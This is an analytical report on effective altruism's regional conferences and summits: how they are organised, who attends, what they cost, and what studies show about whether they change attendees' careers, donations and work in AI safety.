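Many people who want to work on AI safety live far from San Francisco, London and New York. They may find it easier to get to an EAGx or an EA Summit, which local teams run with CEA's support. In 2025, slightly more people went to an EAGx than to an EA Global.

### How a local team gets a conference

A team first proposes an event through CEA's form *Apply to run an EAGx or EA Summit*, stating where it would be and which neighbouring places it would serve. CEA aims to reply within a month. When CEA invited proposals for 2024, it looked for regions with roughly 200 or more people interested in EA, an active local group, no serious visa problems and no competing EAGx. The regions served by an EAGx vary widely in population. East Asia has about 50 times as many people as the Nordic countries, and each had its own EAGx.

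In its call for 2021 events, CEA required organisers to sign an agreement before using the EAGx name and expected the programme to cover all the main EA causes. CEA pays organisers for their time, advises them, and lets them use its systems for applications and meetings.

In the comments on CEA's *Upcoming EA conferences in 2025* (2025), a member of the events team said that recent EAGx conferences had cost between $70,000 and $280,000, including organisers' pay and travel support. CEA aims for a paid team of four to six people who together spend up to 1,500 hours on the event. It assesses each budget separately, and small details can determine whether it thinks an event is worth funding. For example, having a student on the team who can book a cheap university building may change the projected cost by 30%.

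The local team chooses the speakers and admits the attendees, but it still depends on CEA for some basic things. Hutton and Loughhead report in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* that applications once closed early by mistake. The organisers noticed in the morning, New Zealand time, but the CEA staff who handle the website work in a different time zone and didn't fix it until late that evening. Some people may not have applied as a result. The organisers of EAGxNYC, a 2023 conference in New York, had no definite budget until less than four months before the event, which made it harder to negotiate with venues.

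### Who gets in

EAGx organisers use broader admission criteria than EA Global and prefer applicants from their region, while CEA doesn't favour EA Global applicants from any particular place. EA Summits require a minimal application or none.

An EAGx isn't always easier to get into than EA Global, even though its admission is broader. The organisers of EAGxNigeria in July 2025 planned for 200 people and received 917 applications. They accepted 443 (48%), whereas CEA accepted 84% of applicants to EA Global in 2024. The organisers said they turned down many good applicants because the venue was full.

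Giving priority to local people is also difficult in practice. In New York, most rejections were because of where applicants lived, and the organisers put otherwise qualified people from elsewhere on a waiting list. Many New Yorkers then applied late. The organisers roughly estimated that only a third to a half of attendees were local.

Hutton and Loughhead were unsure how selective to be for EAGxAustralasia, which had 242 attendees. They took a chance on one last-minute applicant, who found the event too advanced and had a bad time, but several other newcomers had a very good time. A few hundred applicants is a small enough number that organisers can at least try to help the less experienced ones. The New York team noted likely mentors and mentees as it read applications, and sent each group a list of the other. One mentor received 15 names and met most of those people together for an hour,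 which the mentor considered a much better use of time than separate meetings.

### Ten years of growth

The first EAGx conferences took place in Boston and Berkeley on 30 April 2016. About 80 people came to the Berkeley conference. Shah and Cotra, who helped organise it, didn't think it had achieved much compared with the other work of their student club.

By the tenth anniversary in April 2026, CEA had supported 67 EAGx events and 18 EA Summits. These events had drawn over 24,500 attendees in 20 countries, or about 290 per event. The largest was EAGxBoston in 2022, with 935 people. CEA planned 10 EAGx events and at least 22 summits for 2026. *Upcoming conferences* listed summits that autumn in cities including Lusaka, Wellington and Warsaw.

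| People attending | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% |
| EAGx | 2,866 | 3,238 | 13% |
| EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 | 168% |
| Virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 | 114% |

CEA reports that EAGx grew by 20%, but its attendance figures imply 13%. It also counted a student summit in London as an EAGx. Established conferences may have grown by less than 13% on average, because the 2025 total includes new ones in Nigeria and Brazil.

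### Why CEA added summits

CEA had found that EAGx conferences were cost-effective largely because they cost relatively little per attendee, and it wanted to see how much cheaper an event could be. One model was a picnic in New York, where more than 120 people had a full day of talks and meetings for a fraction of the cost of an EAGx. In 2024 CEA gave small grants to teams in Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa to run pilot summits. The summits in Brazil and Nigeria drew enough people for CEA to plan full EAGx conferences there the next year. The South African summit drew fewer people than expected, which CEA learned without paying for a large conference. CEA now expects to try a summit in most new places before it supports an EAGx.

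Summits also have a different purpose, which is to introduce newcomers to EA. EA Global and EAGx mainly help people who already know about EA to get further with their work, and CEA treats recruitment there as a side effect. Summits put less emphasis on one-to-ones, because two newcomers are less likely to help each other and may reinforce each other's misunderstandings. CEA instead wants experienced people to come as mentors. They might talk among themselves in the morning while newcomers attend introductory sessions, then meet the newcomers in the afternoon.

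Summits grew quickly, from 409 attendees at the three pilots to more than 1,700 across 2025 and the first four months of 2026. A summit typically costs $10,000 to $30,000 and takes 150 to 400 hours to organise, so a small group can manage one. Summits can also introduce people to AI safety. At the 2025 Istanbul summit, according to AI Safety Turkey's *Effective Altruism Summit*, one of the group's co-founders led a session on the risks of AI and the need for more skilled people in the field.

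### Berkeley, where the AI safety jobs already are

EAGxBerkeley was due to take place on 21–23 August 2026 at Lighthaven in Berkeley, where several AI safety organisations are based, including METR and MIRI. The announcement, *EAGxBerkeley 2026*, said that around 500 people from the Bay Area were expected to attend. It said the event would cover a wide range of causes and include a two-hour opportunity fair on the Friday evening, and it encouraged people to introduce themselves to organisations that were hiring.

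According to its web page, *EAGxBerkeley 2026* gave priority to people from the Bay Area and the rest of the West Coast. It also welcomed experienced people from elsewhere who could mentor, and the page listed AI first among their possible fields. The organisers planned to release the full programme through Swapcard. They don't seem to have published an attendance figure, a list of exhibitors or any feedback since.

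The 2022 conference in Berkeley gives some idea of what to expect. *EAGxBerkeley 2022 retrospective* reports that attendees averaged 9.5 one-to-ones and 8.1 new connections, and rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 8.5 out of 10, though only 34% answered the survey. In 2025, attendees averaged 10 new connections in Amsterdam and 10.9 in Nigeria. The gap is small and the events were years apart, but it would make sense if many people at the Berkeley event already knew each other.

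An AI safety researcher in Berkeley can also meet colleagues at work, at other conferences or over dinner. The local EAGx is probably most useful to people nearby who don't yet know anyone in the field, such as a software engineer in Oakland who has just finished an online course.

Organisers in a large American city may struggle to meet demand for AI content. In New York, attendees were far more interested in AI safety and governance than in other causes, and the organisers had to search for experienced AI speakers at short notice. They suspected they were partly responsible, because more people interested in other causes might have applied if they had announced some of the speakers on those subjects earlier.

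### Amsterdam

EAGxAmsterdam drew 517 people from across Europe in December 2025, up from 380 at the previous Dutch conference, in Utrecht. It was the first EAGx for 53% of them.

EA Netherlands' *The Lineup for EAGxAmsterdam 2025 is Here! Apply by December 8th* (2025) lists 31 talks and workshops, six of them about AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that AI as capable as people was more likely to arrive in 2032 than in 2027. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, spoke about a campaign for international agreements on what AI must never do. The programme also included two staff members from Coefficient Giving and an AI safety meetup.

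Organisers from two local AI safety groups, AISIG and DNAIS, ran a workshop on how to start and sustain such a group. A civil servant who leads the Dutch government's international AI strategy taught a session on changing policy from the inside. The Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe, explained how to enter that field.

The organisers were pleased with the result, and attendees rated their likelihood of recommending the conference at 8.86 out of 10. However, *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reports that the rooms for one-to-ones were too loud for a proper conversation, a serious fault at a conference built around these meetings. The December date also clashed with exams and holidays, and women's share of survey respondents fell from 40% to 35%.

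When a reader asked the team leader, James Herbert, how he knew that professional marketing had caused the sharp rise in applications, he said he didn't, but his best guess was that it explained 30 to 35% of the increase. Only about 2% of survey respondents credited the Instagram advertisements, though Herbert thought people who came through them were less likely to fill in the survey.

Herbert doesn't say in the write-up whether anyone found a job or collaborator in AI safety. When Herbert wrote it, the organisers had no confirmed funding for another conference in 2026 or 2027.

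### Abuja

About 290 people came to EAGxNigeria in Abuja in July 2025. Nearly three-quarters of those accepted lived in Nigeria, and most of the others came from elsewhere in Africa, including Kenya, Uganda and South Africa. They included students, health workers, researchers, civil servants and organisers of university groups.

The subjects included AI safety, global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and nuclear security. All the speakers worked on problems relevant to the region, and most came from it. Fourteen organisations had stalls, but the organisers haven't said how many of those organisations worked on AI.

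One volunteer, who helped run the EA group at Ahmadu Bello University, said that one-to-ones at the conference had persuaded them to learn technical AI and work on AI safety. The three-day regional conference changed the volunteer's plans, but they still had to look for money and training afterwards, and asked online for advice, contacts and grants.

The organisers called the event a success but listed what had gone wrong. Faulty screens delayed the schedule by 40 minutes, food ran short early on, and some volunteers were unclear about their duties on the first day. Attendees used Swapcard less than the team had hoped. They booked 422 one-to-ones, and 208 people had at least one. The average number of new connections, 10.9, was still slightly higher than in Amsterdam, which suggests many people met without the app.

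### Building local work or helping people leave

Organisers disagree about whether members should stay in the region. CEA notes that some local groups help members join organisations elsewhere, by working remotely or moving, while others try to attract and keep people in the hope of eventually building organisations locally. CEA supports both approaches.

Regional events can help local groups form. In *Celebrating EAGxLatAm and EAGxIndia*, a Chilean organiser recalls meeting enough other Chileans at a conference for Latin America to start a national group. The organiser would probably never have found most of them otherwise. The organiser also met CEA's head of groups there for the first time, though they lived in the same city.

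There is less evidence that the events create AI safety work in their own regions. *Celebrating EAGxLatAm and EAGxIndia* reports that two other attendees at the same Latin American conference convinced someone to work directly on AI safety, but the published comment doesn't say where that person went next. The attendee who got an alignment grant after EAGxSingapore was later accepted by MATS, which is based in Berkeley.

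The Abuja survey shows why people may have to look abroad. It asked attendees what they planned to do as a result of the conference and let them choose several answers.

| Looking for an opportunity | People | Offering one | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for a full-time job | 53 | Hire someone full-time | 5 |
| Apply for a grant, funding or scholarship | 77 | Find someone to fund | 9 |

About ten times as many attendees planned to look for a full-time job as planned to offer one, though these answers cover all causes and one employer may hire several people. Some job seekers will find work with employers who didn't attend, but those who want to work on AI safety will often have to apply to organisations in other countries. Thirty-nine attendees intended to start a new EA project, and 28 intended to start a new organisation.

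The AI policy session in Amsterdam also pointed people towards jobs elsewhere. Talos says it has helped 70% of its alumni into jobs at places such as the EU's AI Office, the British government's AI institute and the OECD. For someone in Amsterdam, taking such a job usually means moving to Brussels, London or Paris. But a Dutch specialist may do more for AI safety in the Netherlands by working in Brussels than by staying, because European AI policy is made there.

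AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded in 2025, combines the two aims. It has started groups at six or more universities. *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety* describes the hub's purpose as finding and training African talent for the field worldwide, but doesn't mention EAGxNigeria, so the conference may have had nothing to do with the hub's founding. If the hub's best graduates move to London, they may do more useful research there, but the next students in Abuja will have fewer experienced people to learn from. Graduates who work remotely or come back to teach would reduce this loss.

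Indian attendees seem to want more support at home. In a survey reported in *Inside EA India*, 36 of 59 respondents wanted regional retreats or fellowships after the conference, and 33 wanted Indian funding circles or project incubators. These would help people to stay, which a single weekend can't do. The organisers of EAGxPrague planned follow-up on a smaller scale in May 2025. After a programme with several talks on AI safety, small teams would work on projects with mentors in a hackathon of two and a half days, open to anyone (*EAGxPrague 2025*).

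On this evidence, regional events are better at starting groups and changing people's plans than at creating local AI safety jobs. The evidence is thin, though, because organisers usually survey attendees within days or weeks of the event. Nobody seems to have published a survey taken two years later, which could show where attendees live, whether they work on AI safety and whether their employer is local.

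### The cost of distance

People in poorer countries may still face a long and expensive journey to the nearest conference. CEA said in 2023 that it had not yet held an EAGx in sub-Saharan Africa because other Africans often struggled to get visas for South Africa, where many of the people interested in EA lived, and because flights within the continent were very expensive. CEA wondered whether several small events would work better than one large one, and the summits have since made that easier to try.

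The organisers of EAGxNigeria spent about $61,500 on the conference, including staff, and a further $63,700 on travel support. They also wrote visa letters and a guide to applying for a Nigerian visa. CEA says that bringing people to a distant EAGx can cost more than running another one closer to them.

Travel money also attracts fraud. The Australasian organisers caught several fake applicants trying to get travel support paid in advance. Organisers can protect themselves by reimbursing people afterwards, but this is little help to someone who can't afford to pay for the flight upfront.

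Moving a conference closer to some people can cause other problems. In the discussion of *EAGxIndia 2025* (2025), local members objected to meeting in Delhi in December, when the air is often badly polluted. The organisers answered that a large majority of attendees at the earlier conferences in Jaipur and Bengaluru had come from the Delhi area. Waiting for the next available date, in March 2026, would have meant no conference in 2025. The organisers accepted that some people would stay away because of the pollution.

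Several attendees at the Latin American conference said that so much of the programme was in English that some people couldn't follow it.

### Online events

Virtual events require no flights or visas, and attendance more than doubled in 2025. Most of the increase probably came from EA Connect in December. Registrations overstate attendance, since people can easily sign up for an online event and then miss it. CEA counted 2,630 people at all its virtual events that year, fewer than had registered for EA Connect alone.

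Organisers of a regional online event can also choose hours that suit people in several countries. EA India Talks' *EA India Virtual* offered short talks over two evenings in May 2026, with AI safety as one of four themes. It ran from 9 pm to 11:30 pm in India, which was late afternoon in London and morning in San Francisco.

Online events are less effective for meeting people. At the hybrid EA Global in London in 2021, people who attended online made about a quarter as many new connections as those who attended in person. A student in Lusaka can learn a good deal about what AI safety researchers do from an online talk, but a summit in their own city is probably a better place to start looking for a collaborator or someone to recommend them for a job.

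## What the conferences cost and whether they change what people do

Donors pay most of the cost of EA Global. CEA justifies the subsidy by what attendees do afterwards, such as taking more useful jobs, starting projects and giving more to charity. The costs are fairly well known, but the effects on attendees are much less certain. A study that compared attendees with people who did not attend found no credible change after six months.

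### The cost per attendee

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), EA Globals cost an average of about $2,000 per attendee in 2022 and 2023, and about $1,600 in 2024. *A reflection on EA Global London* puts the 2025 London conference at around $850 per attendee after subtracting ticket income, whereas the earlier figures seem to be gross. Tickets covered about 16% of the budget in 2024, or roughly $256 per attendee, so the net cost that year was about $1,340. The London figure is still 37% lower. London's size helped, because CEA could spread the fixed costs over more people.

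The London conference cost donors about $850 for each of its 1,596 attendees, or about $1.36 million in total. CEA had also become better at directing travel support. About 98% of the support it approved for London was of use, up from 70 to 75% in the past.

Tickets used to cover very little of what the conferences cost. For San Francisco in 2022, CEA charged £200 by default, with 25% off for people who applied early. CEA (2023) said it expected to charge perhaps $500 for a place that cost it $1,000. The average payment of $256 in 2024 suggests that many people paid a reduced price or nothing. One reader feared that $500 would put off people who weren't yet committed to EA. Another thought those people could go to an EAGx instead, since EAGx conferences seemed about as useful to first-timers and cost much less to run.

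CEA gave two reasons for not charging everyone the full cost. First, many attendees are students or have no stable job. Second, attendees help one another, so a place might be worth $500 to the attendee but $1,000 once the benefit to others is included (CEA's numbers are hypothetical). The second reason applies most to senior people, who give a lot of advice at the conferences and may get little in return.

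The figures leave out staff salaries, software and office space, which CEA reckoned in 2023 would add about 25% to the direct costs of its events. They also leave out the weekend that attendees give up. If the people in London each spent 20 hours at the conference and valued their time at $50 an hour, that time was worth $1.6 million in total, more than CEA's net cost. A father of two wrote that losing a whole weekend to work had mattered much more to him than $200 when he decided to skip the London conference in 2023.

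### Where the money goes

Each EA Global in 2022 and 2023 cost between $2 million and $3.6 million. The 2023 London conference cost about £2 million. CEA spent 64% of that on catering (£739,680) and the venue (£532,918).

Venue and catering costs are hard to separate, because most large venues insist on their own caterers and set a minimum catering bill. For Boston in 2023 the minimum was $540,000, and CEA expected to spend about $550,000 on three meals and a few snacks and drinks. Serving breakfast, lunch and dinner throughout would have cost about $1 million. CEA suspects that venues mark up the food so that they can advertise a lower rent. Smaller items are expensive too. Audiovisual companies charged $1,000 to rent one laptop for a week and about $1,000 a day for each technician.

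Readers suggested using university or company buildings, as the early conferences did. CEA answered that it got a discount at Berkeley in 2016 because one of its staff was a student there. It added that few campuses have a single space where 1,500 people can eat and talk. One reader knew of a yearly event at Harvard with more than 1,000 attendees that cost far less, because a Harvard group helped organise it and the university charged its internal rate. CEA could probably save money this way, but it would need a partner inside the university and might have to spread the conference over several buildings.

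Moving a conference to a cheaper city could simply shift the cost to other people. An employee of a large EA organisation estimated that the move would take up $360,000 worth of attendees' time, assuming that 300 people who would otherwise have commuted each had to travel for 12 hours and that their time was worth $100 an hour. Fares, hotels and meals would add about $300,000, and EA employers, which often have the same donors as CEA, would pay much of it.

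### The complaint about San Francisco

The most expensive EA Global of these years took place in July 2022 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. It cost $3.6 million for an expected attendance of around 1,500, or about $2,400 per person. One attendee found it extravagant, objecting to the endless wine, the number of security guards, the staff collecting empty cups, and the piles of sweaters left over at the end. The attendee also worried about how such spending affected the movement's culture.

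Eli Nathan, who led EA Global, replied that caterers generally charged only for the wine people drank, and that EA attendees drank less than most. The guards kept out tourists from the park next door, and rubbish would have piled up without the cup collectors. CEA had to order the sweaters weeks ahead, before many attendees had registered, and had bought too many large ones.

Nathan's main defence was that the conferences were worth far more than they cost. Someone at an EA organisation had valued their new contacts from EAGxBoston at roughly $5 million in donations, and a global health organisation valued its contacts from EA conferences at $1.25 million or more. These estimates are weak evidence, since neither organisation had to pay that much and Nathan had heard the first figure from a colleague. The critic asked how many of these people would have met anyway. Nathan had no data but was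 very confident that it was fewer than half.

After FTX collapsed, CEA cut meals from five or six to about three, offered only basic snacks and recorded fewer talks. CEA thought the lack of dinners made the 2023 Bay Area conference a bit worse, but attendees reported about as many connections and booked about as many meetings as at conferences with dinner. So the critic seems to have been right that CEA could spend less on comfort without losing many connections or meetings.

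### The price of a connection

Even a frugal conference may be a poor use of money if something cheaper works just as well. One reader suggested that $2,000, roughly the cost of one place at EA Global at the time, would hire a London pub for an evening for about 100 people. At $20 each, the evening would cost 1% as much per person, and the reader bet that people would get more than 1% of the benefit. A member of CEA's events team agreed that such evenings were worthwhile but said that experts will travel to address hundreds of people but not a single room. Large events also give job seekers a wider range of people to meet.

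CEA tried to measure how an event's size affects its value. Ollie Base, who ran its community events programme, compared five EAGx conferences from the second half of 2022 with seven small CEA-funded retreats. Including staff and organiser time, the conferences cost $3.14 million for 3,568 people, or about $880 per person. The retreats cost $203,000 for 129 people, or $1,573 per person. Base took the outcomes from the follow-up survey of about 500 attendees.

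Base then estimated how much of the value CEA could take credit for, using organisers' answers about whether they would have looked for money elsewhere if CEA had refused them. Base judged that about 16% of the conferences' value would have arisen without CEA, so CEA could take credit for 84%. The figure for the retreats was 65%, because they had more alternative funders.

Conference attendees reported an average of 7.1 new connections. Multiplying that by 3,568 people and then by 0.84 gives about 21,300 connections, but Base calculated the total event by event and got 20,667. Dividing $3.14 million by 20,667 gives $152 per connection. Base also calculated the cost per connection that attendees thought might speed their path to impact, and the cost per "impact point", a score for what attendees said the event had led to.

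| Measure | Total after the 16% discount | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 20,667 | $152 |
| Impactful connections | about 8,300 | $378 |
| Impact points | 2,573 | $1,219 |

Base thought the 16% was probably too low, because some organisers said they had no other possible funders when they probably did. The discount also accounts only for the chance that the conference would have taken place anyway, and not for the chance that two people would have met at work, online or at another event. Each additional connection cost $217 if 30% of the connections would have formed anyway, and $304 if half would have, which is the upper limit of Nathan's guess.

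In this comparison, the conferences were 1.4 to 2.1 times as cost-effective as the retreats, depending on the measure. Base's best guess was 1.8, with about 75% confidence that the conferences were better value at all. Nearly all of the advantage came from the conferences' lower cost, since people at retreats reported similar numbers of connections (6.8). But the retreats in the comparison were expensive. An organiser from EA Netherlands replied that its retreats cost at most about €260 per person, excluding staff time, and produced 4.6 connections per person. That is about €57 per connection, less than half the price at the EAGx conferences before any discount.

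Later EAGx conferences have been cheaper too. *EAGxCambridge 2023 retrospective* estimates that the conference produced about 4,200 connections at £53 ($67) each. Limits on travel grants helped keep that cost down. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reports a cost of €387 per attendee, down from €586 at the previous Dutch conference. At ten connections per attendee, that is about €39 per connection.

Connections cost less at online conferences than at in-person ones. EAGxVirtual, one of the five events Base evaluated, cost $50 to $80 per person, or roughly $14 to $22 per connection before the discount. Its attendees made 3.7 connections on average, against 7.8 at the in-person EAGx conferences. CEA's events team acknowledged the lower cost but thought it would be a mistake to choose events on cost per connection alone, because people seemed much less likely to make big career changes after an online event.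 If that is right, a connection made online is worth less than one made in person, even though both count equally in the cost per connection.

### Twenty points for a job

Impact points were Base's attempt to measure what connections lead to. Base read every written answer and scored it on a rough scale.

| What the attendee reported | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting a project in a cause area that EA favours | 50 |
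| Getting a job, internship or full-time grant at an EA organisation | 20 |
| Moving their focus to such a cause area | 10 |
| Meeting a collaborator they intend to work with | 5 |
| Meeting someone who inspired them to take an opportunity or cause more seriously | 1 |

Base reduced each score by how likely the attendee thought the outcome was without the event. For example, a 20-point job would score 10 if the attendee thought they had a 50% chance of getting it anyway, and CEA could claim 8.4 of those points after the 16% discount. At $1,219 per point, a 20-point job corresponds to about $24,400 of spending and a 50-point project to about $61,000. Those amounts would be low for recruiting a good AI safety researcher who would otherwise have done something else, but high for an internship that led nowhere.

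The top three stories from each event accounted for 20 to 55% of its points. Base expected a few outcomes to make up much of the total, since a few charities or researchers also achieve far more than the rest, but acknowledged that the scoring scale was part of the reason. For example, if an event led to three jobs worth 20 points each and inspired 40 people, worth one point each, the jobs would earn 60 of the 100 points. If a job were worth only 5 points, they would earn 15 of 55, or 27%.

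Base's judgement also affected individual scores. The answers about entering AI safety with other researchers' help and about starting a project with ten new contacts both scored between 1 and 5, although a move into a cause area is worth 10 points on the scale and a new project is worth 50. Base may have had good reasons, such as a high chance that both would have happened anyway, but a second scorer could easily have given ten times as much. Base, who ran the programme under evaluation, said that other scales would be reasonable and that scoring the answers again might produce different results.

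The scale has no negative points either, so a conference's score wouldn't fall if an attendee left a good job afterwards and then failed to find work in AI safety. The scale also doesn't distinguish between causes, so it can't show whether the AI safety outcomes were better or worse value than the rest.

The low response rate is another problem. About 500 of the nearly 3,700 attendees (14%) responded, and Base assumed that the others gained as much on average. If they gained half as much, the cost per point at the conferences would rise from $1,219 to about $2,150.

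### The EAGxAustralia study

Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped to organise EAGxAustralia in Melbourne in September 2023, thought that people who had enjoyed a conference would overstate its benefits if asked directly. They instead asked attendees about their recent behaviour and current attitudes, before the conference and again about six months later, and put the same questions to people who hadn't gone.

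The researchers invited all of the roughly 300 successful applicants to fill in the first survey, and closed it the night before the main programme began. They recruited the comparison group through the conference mailing list, EA Facebook groups and personal invitations, and also included people who had been accepted but didn't attend. This group answered in October and November. Everyone who completed the second survey, between March and May 2024, received a sticker and could direct a donation of 50 Australian dollars to a charity. About 42% of each group dropped out between the surveys, which left 78 people.

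Twenty of the 21 questions had numerical answers. Respondents said how many EA events they had attended in the past six months, how many people in EA they knew well enough to ask a favour, how much they had donated and how important EA was in their lives. They rated causes, including AI risk, by how much priority EA should give them. They also said when they had last done things such as read an EA book, volunteer, apply for a grant or apply to work at an EA organisation.

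Attendees and non-attendees were very different from the start. Attendees had been to more events (5.7 against 3.1), knew more people they could ask for a favour (12.9 against 4.9) and had applied for jobs and grants more recently. They had also donated much less. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspected that non-attendees were older and more often in established careers, but they had not asked about age.

Because of these differences, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed, not where each group ended up. If something such as rising rents changes both groups by the same amount, it cancels out when one group's change is subtracted from the other's. The donations over six months, in Australian dollars, were as follows.

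| | Before the conference | Change six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | $839 | +$43 |
| Non-attendees | $2,430 | −$1,263 |

Subtracting the second change from the first gives 43 − (−1,263) = $1,306. Taken at face value, the conference raised donations by $1,306 per attendee compared with what they would otherwise have given. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance if the conference had no effect (p = 0.004).

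Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't believe the conference had caused the difference in donations. Nearly all of it came from non-attendees giving less, and missing the conference seems unlikely to have made them halve their donations. The timing of the surveys is a better explanation. Many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June. The first survey covered that month and the second didn't, so someone who gave only then would seem to have stopped. Without the three largest donors in the comparison group, the difference fell to $341 and was no longer significant. With 20 measures, a striking result is also more likely to appear by chance. If the measures were independent and the conference had no effect, there would still be about an 8% chance that at least one would reach p = 0.004.

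None of the other 19 measures showed a significant difference, including the priority people gave to AI risk. Both groups answered much as they had six months earlier. Fodor and Tidmarsh concluded they could rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures. They also found no clear pattern in the written answers about people's plans for improving the world.

The answers about favours are hard to reconcile with CEA's figures. CEA also counts connections as people whom attendees could ask for a favour, and in-person EAGx attendees in late 2022 reported 7.8 new ones on average. If Melbourne was similar and the connections lasted, the attendees' average should have risen from 12.9 to about 20. Some connections may replace older ones or fade, although Base got about the same number when asking people again months after an event. People may also be bad at counting everyone they could ask.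 One non-attendee answered 200 in the first survey and 100 in the second. But the lack of any clear increase is a good reason not to assume that all 155,000 connections in CEA's total are lasting additions to people's networks.

### What the study could have missed

The Australian study was too small to reliably detect modest effects. One reader, using a tool built by the researcher Willem Sleegers, calculated that with 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees, the study had only a 22.8% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points on its rating scales. A difference of that size would result if a fifth of attendees moved up one level, for example from volunteering within the past month to volunteering within the past week. An 80% chance would require about 200 people in each group. The calculation is approximate, partly because it doesn't use the actual correlation between people's first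 and second answers. A study can detect smaller changes when that correlation is higher.

Rare but large changes are even easier to miss. If a conference transforms the careers of 2% of attendees, a sample of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of them. If it transforms the careers of 10%, the sample would include about four. Even if each of them moved up two levels on a scale, the average would rise by only 0.2 (4 × 2 ÷ 40), which the study would probably have missed.

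CEA's events team, which praised the study, believes that most of the value comes from a few such cases. It didn't expect to change its view of how the conferences work. It mainly wants attendees to find new roles, opportunities and collaborators, and many of the study's questions were about other things. But it also wants them to donate more and make lasting connections, and it was interested that the study found no long-term effect on either. Fodor and Tidmarsh accepted that a small minority might benefit greatly, but said this doesn't change the result for most attendees.

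Several readers thought the people in the study had little room to change. Someone who already volunteers, donates a tenth of their income and attends every local event can't become much more engaged, though they can still do more good. One reader had been giving away half their income and running a local group before moving into biosecurity. They thought the move had greatly increased their impact, though their involvement in EA barely had room to grow. An engaged software engineer who moves into AI safety might likewise answer the study's questions much the same way before and after.

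Repeat attendees cause a similar problem. If earlier conferences had already made them more involved, their answers before the Melbourne conference would reflect that. Two readers said their first EAGx had made by far the most difference to them, and one of them now works in community building as a result. Fodor and Tidmarsh had considered asking who was attending for the first time, but decided it wouldn't help much because newcomers are often becoming more involved anyway.

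The most serious objection is that attendees might have become less involved in EA without the conference. Difference-in-differences assumes that attendees and the comparison group would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But people may be most likely to attend when they are unusually involved in EA, and most people who are unusually involved later become less so. If the conference prevented this decline, the attendees' stable answers would be evidence that it worked. The study's defenders replied that the benefit would then have to cancel the decline almost exactly on many different measures. That would be quite a coincidence, but ruling it out would require following people through several conferences.

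### Asking people how they got their jobs

A survey can avoid the problem of rare successes by starting with people who already have the jobs. Coefficient Giving asked people working on global catastrophic risks about their careers, and a third said EA Global and EAGx had significantly helped. This is the best sign that the conferences matter to people in AI safety and related fields.

This doesn't mean that a third of these people would be doing something else without the conferences. "Significantly helped" could describe someone who changed careers after a conversation, or someone who had already decided to and found an employer a few months sooner. People active in EA also tend to read the same websites, take the same courses and know the same advisers. Each of these may have helped too, and if a survey lets people name several influences, the percentages can add up to well over 100%.

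The survey also can't show how many attendees got nothing from the conferences or made a bad career move, because it covers people who found work in the field. The EA Survey has a milder version of this problem, since people who went to one conference and then left the movement are unlikely to fill it in. The figure covers all catastrophic risks, so the share in AI safety could be higher or lower.

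### Evaluations since 2025

The CEA events team said in its response to the Australian study that it had been doing much more evaluation internally and hoped to share it soon. In February 2026, *Building sustainable momentum* acknowledged that CEA still needed better evaluation to judge how cost-effective its work was. CEA doesn't seem to have published anything since that measures what EA Global attendees went on to do.

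CEA had hired Rory Fenton in January to lead this work. When asked whether it had considered measuring its effects on careers and donations, Fenton called them a top priority but was still learning the job and had no answer yet.

CEA counts how many recent users of its programmes are in jobs it judges to be high-impact. The number rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025, although CEA estimated the end of the year because of a problem with its data supplier. CEA therefore reaches people who do this kind of work, but some may have had their jobs before attending a conference, so the count doesn't show that the programmes got them there. It also leaves out people who do good mainly through donations.

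Giving pledges are easier to value. At EA Global and EAGx conferences in 2025, 151 people pledged to give 10% of their income and 205 made a trial pledge. Giving What We Can counts a trial as a tenth of a full pledge, so the total was equivalent to 171.5 full pledges, up from 97.7 in 2024. It estimates that each full pledge leads to an extra $15,000 for highly effective charities over its lifetime, which would make the 2025 pledges worth about $2.6 million. The New York conference accounted for 41 full and 37 trial pledges, worth about $670,000. If that conference cost $850 per attendee, as London did, the pledges would cover around four-fifths of its net cost. But this assumes that none of these people would have pledged elsewhere, and CEA hasn't yet estimated how much credit it deserves.

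EA Netherlands, whose co-director led the Amsterdam conference, planned to commission outside research on how its work affects careers and donations, and to publish the findings. The research would also cover its courses and local events, so it might not isolate the conference's effect.

### Which evidence to trust

The Australian study is small, but it is the best evidence of the effect on a typical attendee because it is the only one of these evaluations with a comparison group. Its results make large average effects on people's involvement in EA unlikely. It provides little evidence about careers, for which Base's follow-up survey is more useful. People are unlikely to be wrong about whether they got a job, and many can tell who introduced them to the employer, but they are much less reliable on whether they would have found a similar job anyway.

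The survey of people in catastrophic-risk work is the next strongest evidence. It is good evidence that conferences were part of many successful careers, but not of how many careers they changed. Counts of connections made by the end of a weekend are weaker, because they mostly show that people met and got on. Scores for how likely attendees are to recommend the conference are weaker still, since people can enjoy a conference that doesn't change what they do.

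A randomised trial would be better than any of these. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested admitting a random half of about 60 borderline applicants. One reader objected that borderline applicants may gain less than strong ones. But turning away strong applicants at random would upset them and could deprive the conference of speakers and volunteers.

A cheaper option, raised in the same discussion, is to follow people who were accepted but couldn't come. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their EA Global tickets for lack of money. They were probably poorer than those who came, so the comparison wouldn't be perfect, but CEA had judged both groups by the same standard. If 42% dropped out, as in Australia, about 125 would remain, so two years of cancellations would supply the roughly 200 people the study needed.
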